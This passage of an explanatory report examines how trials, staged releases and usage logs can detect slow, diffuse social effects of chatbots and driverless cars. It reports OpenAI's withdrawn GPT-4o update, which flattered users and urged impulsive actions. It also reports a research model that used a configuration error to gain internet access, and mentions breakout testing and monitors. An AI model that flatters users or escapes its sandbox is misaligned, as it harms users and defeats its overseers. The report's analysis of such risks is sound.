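Bean and colleagues found that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73 per cent of conversations with users, often because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. When a model did make a correct suggestion, users failed to pick it out about half of the time. The models also reacted unpredictably to small changes in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very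 similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the usual tests without human participants would have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, who named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time but had difficulty with different cases than real people did. This casts doubt on plans to test slow effects on simulated populations, though better simulations may be more accurate.

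These participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully or might panic. The trial also measured decisions in one sitting. It would take a much longer trial to find out whether people who rely on chatbots gradually become worse at judging when to see a doctor.

### Stories that grow more alike

Some effects exist only in a group, so researchers have to measure the group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned each writer to be offered no story ideas from GPT-4, one idea, or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

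The readers rated stories by writers who could use up to five AI ideas 8.1 per cent higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were). The least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other, and the increase in similarity was about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided stories. As with the application letters, no reader could have noticed this from a single story.

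Researchers have seldom looked for diffuse effects. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pooled earlier experiments, drew on 127 comparisons, only six of which compared the diversity of work that people produced with and without AI. Across those six, which had 1,017 participants, diversity was on average 0.86 standard deviations lower with AI. That is a large effect, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.33.

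Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how diversity changes as more people use the same AI. They define diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. Call this H for two unaided works, A for two works made with AI, and M for one of each. If a share x of people use AI, a random pair is unaided with probability (1 − x)², AI-assisted with probability x², and mixed with probability 2x(1 − x). So:

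diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Suppose H is 0.60, A is 0.40 and M is 0.65, because AI-assisted stories resemble each other but differ from what people write alone. When 10 per cent of people use AI, diversity rises slightly, to 0.607. It falls to 0.575 when half of them do and to 0.40 when everyone does. A company that released the tool to a tenth of its users would see a small gain in diversity and could easily conclude, wrongly, that a full release would also increase it.

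The formula also shows why a modest trial can estimate this particular effect at full use. Each participant works alone, so researchers can collect 50 works made with AI and 50 without, then mix them in any proportion. Nguyen and colleagues did this for short stories and scientific hypotheses. AI generally improved quality, and diversity generally fell as its use spread, most steeply when people copied its answers. The method would not capture what happens when writers read each other's work or publishers change what they buy, since nobody in the experiment chose whether to adopt AI.

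The loss also depends on how a company designs the tool. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, diversity at full use fell slightly for stories and rose for hypotheses. Using five models and many personas instead of one model kept diversity higher in most settings. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by adding ten AI personas, likewise attributes the sameness to giving everyone the same AI. Nguyen and colleagues also predicted the diversity curve for a design they had left out of their calculations, with a typical error of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made predictions only within the same kinds of task, so errors might be larger for a new task.

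### When short tests mislead

| Trial | People | Length | Randomised comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | 8 weeks | Covert argument or ordinary chatbot | Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Friendly or cold chatbot | More attachment, no difference in wellbeing |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant effects |
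| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in social health |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 | 5 days | Personalised or ordinary chatbot | Changes in advice-seeking and sharing |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | One sitting | AI or usual sources | Worse at naming conditions, no better at choosing care |
| Doshi and Hauser | 293 writers | One sitting | AI ideas or none | Better stories that were more alike |

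Short tests overstate an effect when they guarantee exposure to something people would rarely encounter in ordinary use, as the open conversation about basic income did. They also overstate effects that wear off. A friendly chatbot's advantage in the first session was nearly three times what remained after a month, so a company that judged it by that session would have expected too much. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when friendliness appeals most.

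By contrast, a single conversation would have missed the effect on attachment. A month with a friendly version of the chatbot also made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI is conscious, while one conversation had no detectable effect. A short test can therefore overstate persuasion and understate dependence, even when the same researchers run it on the same chatbot. Repetition does not always strengthen an effect, though. In the covert persuasion trial, weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing.

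None of these trials followed anyone for a year, so they cannot show whether attachment to a chatbot deepens or fades, whether it eventually replaces friendships, whether small shifts in opinion add up, or whether people lose skills they have stopped practising. Studies that follow users for longer without random assignment can describe such changes but cannot easily establish what caused them.

### Who takes part, who leaves and which model they use

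Paying participants alters how much they use a system. Velez and colleagues paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 for the whole study, plus bonuses for using the chatbot or playing the games on more days. Such payments keep people talking who would otherwise have stopped, which makes exposure more likely. But a trial that schedules 5 or 10 minutes a day provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night.

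Volunteers also differ from the public, and randomising them only makes the groups in a trial similar to each other. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and randomised about one in 1,600 of them. Of those randomised, 83 per cent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 per cent of all registered voters in the three states.

Novelty can distort a trial in either direction, because people may be charmed by a new chatbot or may not yet trust it. The four weeks of ordinary use before the persuasion trial were partly meant to deal with this. Participants' average trust in the service rose during that time from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

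People who drop out can bias a result if the system influenced who left. In the persuasion trial, 81 per cent of each group answered the final survey, and those who answered appeared similar across groups. The missing people in the covert group would have to have moved about 0.15 standard deviations in the opposite direction to cancel the effect, which seems unlikely. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only people who finished, which is riskier in a small trial, but their dropouts were split fairly evenly, with 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the word-game group.

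The models tested in a trial soon go out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when GPT-4o and Llama 3 were no longer leading models. Newer models may well ask better questions about symptoms, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher scores will help real users. Their explanation will probably stay accurate for longer than their exact percentages, because people will go on leaving out symptoms that they don't know are important.

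Kirk and colleagues' design suggests a way round the problem. They varied friendliness in steps instead of testing one product, so they could estimate how attachment and other outcomes change as friendliness increases. They then scored 100 other models on the same scale and found that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. Researchers could score a new model before its release and use the result to predict its effects, without waiting for another month-long trial. The prediction would hold only if friendliness affects people in much the same way in every model, and confirming that would take further trials.

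## Releasing a system in steps

A staged release makes a system available to increasingly large groups of real users. Nobody pays them to take part, and a large company can include far more people than any trial of a chatbot has enrolled. Whether this reveals a diffuse effect depends on what the company measures at each step and how long it waits before the next.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but published only a version with 124 million. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI released larger versions in May (355 million parameters) and August (774 million), and the full model in November.

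Each step released a more powerful model to the same audience, since anyone could download every version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research organisations studied the larger versions early, looking at whether readers believed the text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had and whether software could detect it. OpenAI also watched for misuse and for other groups building similar models.

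Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. In August, it had said that related Cornell research made it more cautious, because 72 per cent of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. Both responses are reasonable, because the text was already convincing and the full model's was only slightly more so. But OpenAI had not named a score that would stop the release, so it could have used such results to justify either decision.

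By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing it. That was weak reassurance, because convincing fake text is hard to recognise. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, and the company had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If one article in 100 is synthetic, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of human articles, about 84 per cent of the articles it flags will be human. OpenAI had also predicted that the public would have to become more sceptical of what they read online. That would be a diffuse effect, and none of the company's November findings measured it.

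Waiting longer would have achieved less and less. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. A company can reverse a release only while it keeps the model on its own computers, so OpenAI could not have taken GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, first as a hosted service, but the model itself leaked 12 days later.

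### The usual steps

Companies that host their models typically start with their own staff, then add trusted testers, a small share of users and finally everyone.

Staff at the AI company compare the new model with the current one in their daily work. They report failures quickly, and the company can read the logs, but they poorly represent users who are lonely, ill or very young.

Trusted testers bring other kinds of knowledge, but they usually produce a list of problems and have no comparison group. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that testers may worry about losing access if they share unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board should choose the testers, but acknowledges that a staged release may still not reveal every use of a model.

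The small share of users usually takes part in an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some people the new version and compares them with people who still have the old one. Statistically, this is the strongest step. One per cent of 500 million users is 5 million people, far more than the earlier depression example required. But a large sample helps only if the company measures the right outcome and runs the test for long enough.

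After the full release, no comparison group remains unless the company keeps some users on the old version. The company can watch for complaints, incidents and sudden changes in use, and any of these may lead it to reverse the release. A slow change in its users would probably cause none of them.

Comparing each version only with the one before also lets small changes accumulate unnoticed. If ten updates in a row each made a chatbot 0.02 standard deviations more flattering, each would look negligible, but they would add up to 0.2. To notice this, the company would have to keep comparing new versions with a fixed old one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* found no standard length for the steps, and notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

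### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, which are scored by several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

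OpenAI then tested the combined model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Internal experts also talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

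The scores on the fixed prompts were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were thinking more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the experts' unease against the good results and chose to launch.

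The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

| Step | Result | What the step missed |
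|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Generally good scores | Flattery, because no test scored it |
| Expert testing | Some unease about the model's manner | How flattery affects a user over time |
| Safety tests | Nothing that blocked the launch | Harm to ordinary users who enjoyed the replies |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Any effect that users' approval did not reflect |
| Full release | Problem clear by Sunday | Any lasting change in the users |

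The fixed prompts and expert sessions examined only the model, so they could not have detected small or late changes in its users. The A/B test could have detected small effects and ruled out other causes, because OpenAI could include many people and compare similar groups. Its weakness was the choice of outcomes. If flattery slowly made people dependent on the chatbot, they would presumably use it more, and a company that treats more use as a good sign would mistake the harm for a success.

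A small A/B test is also bad at detecting effects that arise between people. Suppose a couple have quarrelled and each asks ChatGPT who was right. If the new model tells each of them that they were right, the quarrel may get worse. If 1 per cent of users are independently assigned to the test, both partners will have the new model in only one such couple in 10,000, whereas after the full release both will have it in every such couple.

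### Why approval was a poor proxy

The A/B test probably measured accurately whether users liked the new model. OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as a proxy for whether the model was good for them. A thumbs-down often does identify a bad answer, such as code that doesn't run. But someone who asks whether to quit their job can't know right away whether the advice was good, and may well prefer to hear that the plan is brilliant. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

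OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both the training and the A/B test, so the test was also a weak check on the training. A model that has learnt to earn approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not it has improved in other ways. In the heart drug trial, too, the measure that the drugs had already improved could not reveal the deaths they caused.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as grounds for blocking future launches, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain even small updates to users. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

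The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the experts. His blog post, also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a computer outage. The experts were right this time, but stopping every release that made them uneasy would probably block many harmless changes of style. OpenAI could instead have tested their concern by having people score replies from both versions for flattery. By the earlier formula, about 174 replies from each version would usually have been enough to detect a shift of 0.3 standard deviations.

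The quick reversal is limited evidence that releasing a system first and watching it closely works for diffuse effects, because this flattery was crude enough for people to notice in single replies. Neither of the company's accounts includes any measure of how the flattery affected users.

### Driverless cars

Staged release works much better when the harm is a crash. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, tests its cars on closed courses, then in phases on public roads, before carrying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 1,020 such crashes instead of about 180.

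Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to federal regulators, whereas the figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it has not been able to adjust for the time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the cars are safer than a typical driver but not necessarily safer than a careful one.

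An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute analysed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. In newer figures, Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Both results can be right, because the institute studied an earlier period and included crashes without injuries.

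This record covers only the conditions in which Waymo collected it. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. Waymo stopped this service in May 2026 and recalled the software after some cars drove into sections closed for construction. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May.

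Waymo's cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Over those two months, there was roughly one incident for every 47,000 passes. The rate on freeways was probably higher, because the daily figure appears to include city streets. At one in 47,000, testers would have needed about 140,000 passes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

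Waymo began restoring freeway rides on 29 July, starting with Phoenix. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted because earlier corrections and restrictions had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other cities. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no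 collisions or injuries.

It soon became obvious that the first repair had failed, because a car driving in a closed lane does so at a specific time and place, and often on video. Officials could act before anyone was hurt, and they could restrict the part of the service that had failed while leaving the cars running on city streets. California ties its approvals to particular conditions. For example, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a new passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted because it was expanding its operating area and adding a new vehicle. Confining a chatbot to approved uses would be harder, because a conversation about homework can turn into one about loneliness.

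Even for self-driving cars, a staged release reveals only the harms that somebody measures. Crash records can't show whether cheap robotaxis add to traffic or draw passengers away from buses, which would be diffuse effects.

### Restricted releases and internal reviews

In 2026 AI companies began to restrict the first release of some models because of the harm they could do if misused. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software with it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was much better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests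 to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

A restricted release makes sense when a model could be used for hacking, because defenders can use the delay to repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. It reveals little about how the model affects ordinary people, because the security engineers who get early access are unlikely to use it for companionship or schoolwork.

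OpenAI now has gates earlier in a model's life as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides that life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move:

- During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its models try to break out of their isolated environments.
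- Before staff use a model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, the company runs further safety tests and examines alerts from staff use, and outsiders test its most capable models.

These reviews partly answer Korzekwa's objection that a dangerous model could do damage before anyone deploys it. They have led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the safety standards. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a further goal of requiring a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, before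 training continues. It expresses doubt that such arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

### What the gates are for

The most clearly defined gates concern abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous ability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reviews separate reports on the model's abilities and its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy it, and the company's leaders decide.

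Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can look for that ability directly, and one convincing demonstration may be enough to show that a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar rules at other companies, including commitments to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the company has suitable protections.

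Two of OpenAI's commitments are more relevant to diffuse effects. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe, covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that this category includes influence operations and election interference, and that OpenAI recommends safeguards and continued monitoring as well as checks before release. An influence operation can spread small effects over many voters, but someone has to organise it, and investigators may be able to trace the accounts involved. If a chatbot slightly shifted its users' opinions without anyone intending it, the effect would be harder to find.

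The other commitment is to block launches over flattery and similar behaviour. This can actually stop a release, but the decision depends on what the model writes rather than on what happens to the people who read it.

None of these gates makes release depend on measured changes in users or in the schools and job markets around them. This is partly because a company can test a model's hacking ability in days or weeks, while an effect on friendships might take a year to measure.

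## Observing systems in wide use

After a release, researchers can use hiring records, chat logs and surveys to look for effects on users and the people around them. These sources can cover far more people or much longer periods than the trials described so far. But nobody assigned the users at random, so researchers have to find a fair comparison afterwards. A large freelance website has recorded something very similar to the earlier hypothetical example of application letters losing their value.

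### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com connects employers with people who do short jobs online. On 19 April 2023 it launched a tool that wrote cover letters for particular jobs. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had it or which letters it had written.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after it. They scored how well each letter was tailored to its job by comparing the words in the letter with those in the advertisement, giving more weight to unusual words. Before the launch, applicants whose letters scored one standard deviation higher were 17 per cent more likely to get the job.

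To estimate what the tool did for the workers who had it, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of access = (change among workers with access) − (change among workers without it)

The method uses the second change to estimate how the first group would have changed without the tool, so it fails if the two groups would have changed by different amounts anyway. This was a real possibility, because workers with access applied for about nine times as many jobs a week as those without, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks before the launch. Cui and colleagues had to assume that any difference in how the groups responded to GPT-4 had settled within a month.

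Access made workers' letters more tailored, by 0.16 standard deviations on average. It also seemed to raise their chance of a callback (on this site, a private chat with the employer) from about 7.4 to 7.8 per cent. Cui and colleagues call the callback result suggestive because it could disappear if the two groups' callback rates had been following slightly different trends.

The larger change was that employers across the market gave less weight to tailored letters. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 0.49 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the chance by about 0.24 points, 52 per cent less. The fall came within a month and lasted until the study ended. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while those who had never hired there cut it by just over a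 quarter. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past reviews, grew 22 per cent stronger.

Workers who wrote their own letters were also worse off. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 per cent among letters written without the tool, compared with 70 per cent among letters written with it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, so the 36 per cent figure may not reflect human writing alone. These market-wide results also compare the same market before and after the tool was introduced, with no second market that never got it. The link weakened quickly enough to make the tool a likely cause, but the general spread of chatbots probably contributed.

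### A simulated market without useful letters

A weaker link between letters and callbacks matters most if it changes who gets the work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated how much it could change this, using data on coding jobs from the same site. Before chatbots, employers valued a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored as much as a $26 discount, when workers' bids ranged from $30 to $250. This was reasonable, because better letters came from workers who had put in more effort, and those workers were more likely to complete the job. After chatbots spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish successfully.

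The researchers then built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers make their choices. It assumes that able workers find it easier to write a good letter, so they put more effort into it. The analysis has four steps:

1. The researchers use records from before chatbots to estimate how a worker's chance of getting a job depended on the price they asked and the effort they put into the letter.
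2. They assume that workers chose the price and effort that served them best, and work backwards from those choices to each worker's ability and costs.
3. They estimate what employers inferred about ability from letters, and how much they would pay for it.
4. They simulate the same market with letters removed, so that workers compete on price and employers have only prices and profiles to go on.

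In the simulation, employers hire workers from the ablest fifth 19 per cent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This happens because employers can no longer tell which workers are able, and able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when workers compete on price. Wages fall by 5 per cent, and the share of jobs filled falls by 1.5 per cent. The total benefit to workers and employers falls by only 1 per cent, partly because workers no longer spend time on letters.

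These figures describe an extreme case in which letters carry no information. They also depend on the second step, because nobody measured ability directly. On the real site, tailored letters still had some value for getting a callback, and Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled.

The two papers also differ somewhat on whether employers had a good substitute for the lost information. Cui and colleagues think work histories may have partly replaced it. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible in workers' profiles, including reputation, explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. If that is right, employers could have kept filling as many jobs at the same wages while choosing worse workers, and a platform that tracked only its totals would not have detected the decline.

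### Why a small trial would have missed it

The average job in Cui and colleagues' data attracted 51 applications. After the launch, the tool wrote about 17 per cent of all letters, or eight or nine per job. Suppose Freelancer.com had instead run a trial in which only 1 per cent of applications came from workers with access. If those workers had used the tool as often as the real users did, employers would have seen about one letter written by the tool for every ten jobs, and would have had no reason to stop trusting letters.

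A bigger trial would have had a different problem. Let a be the change in a worker's callbacks that comes from having the tool, and m the change that every worker experiences because employers now read letters differently. A trial that compares workers with and without the tool finds:

(a + m) − m = a

The market-wide change cancels out, however many people take part. This is the interference problem again, and it also applies to the difference-in-differences estimate of callbacks. Cui and colleagues found this change because they also asked whether a tailored letter still helped the person who sent it. To answer that, they needed records of everyone's applications from before and after the launch, including those of people who never had the tool.

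### Reading the logs

A chatbot company lacks such market data but can study its users' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for risks to people's autonomy. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

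The researchers could rarely tell from logs what someone values, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm. A chatbot that tells a user "you're right about the government plot" creates a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Users risk distorted judgements when they let the chatbot decide whether they are good people, and distorted actions when they send a partner whatever message it drafts. The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

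One Claude model first screened out conversations irrelevant to these questions, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each remaining conversation on every scale, from none to severe. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and gave the researchers summaries instead of transcripts.

| What the raters found | Share of conversations | Number if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day |
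|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The risks were concentrated in personal conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Chatbots distorted beliefs most often by agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by outright invention.

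The last column of the table is based on the assumption that other chatbots and their users behave like Claude and its users, which Sharma and colleagues do not expect. The rates are also uncertain. In a check against human raters, the model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts a moderate case rated severe as a success. Such mistakes especially affect the rates for rare categories. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, this alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two thirds of the reported figure for distorted beliefs. The researchers warn against reading their figures as precise.

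### Potential harm and actual harm

The researchers looked for statements showing that harm had already happened, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", which some users wrote after sending a message Claude had drafted. This probably misses most cases. Someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy will not report a problem. Most of the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. The raters found no case of distorted value judgements, but the researchers do not conclude from this that there were none.

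Relying on the logs could also lead researchers to overestimate the chatbot's effect, because the logs contain no comparison group. A person who was already convinced that relatives were spying on them might have ended those relationships without the chatbot's encouragement.

Each rating also covers only one conversation, so the flattering chatbot imagined earlier, which slowly changes someone's view of other people over many sessions, could get a mild rating every time. The definition doesn't cover lost skills unless a person needs them to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a student who forgets how to write essays would usually not count.

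To find out whether the risks were growing, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. The share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the logs are not enough to tell whether they caused the rise. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the rated ones.

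Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk. OpenAI had misjudged its flattering update in the same way, by relying on users' approval. A thumbs up was less common than average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, presumably because many of them already regretted it.

### A year with Character.AI

Surveys can follow the same person for longer than a single conversation. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. This follow-up period was far longer than any of the randomised companion trials. Both surveys measured well-being with six questions about things such as loneliness and satisfaction with life. They also asked how intensively people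 used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

Heavy chatbot users tended to remain heavy users. At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive had well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower, after the researchers adjusted for their well-being and use a year before. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be displacing human company.

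Use at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). The paper's main result is an indirect link of about −0.03, which is the product of the link between early and later use (0.42) and the link between later use and well-being (−0.08).

The second of those links comes from answers to the same survey, so it cannot show whether heavier use or lower well-being came first. Someone whose marriage ended during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company. Their answers would look the same as if the chatbot had made them unhappy. The researchers replaced use at the second survey with an estimate of use between the two surveys, made by blending both answers. The link stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier answer. This would happen if unhappiness led to heavier use, but also if only recent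 use affects well-being. With a third survey, the researchers could check whether use at the second was followed by a change in well-being by the third.

The other problem is that 63 per cent of the original participants did not return. Most of them had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and could not be reached. About 92 per cent of the roughly 478 people still on it answered, so few people refused. But those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. If happy heavy users were particularly likely to drop out, the remaining sample would make heavy use look more harmful than it was.

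Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a standard method, the Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from their first answers and adjusts the later analysis for it. The method cannot fully correct for things the first survey did not record, such as what happened to people during the year. The drop-out also makes the simple averages misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but the people who returned had been less satisfied from the start, so some of the apparent fall is due to more satisfied people dropping out.

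### What monitoring covers

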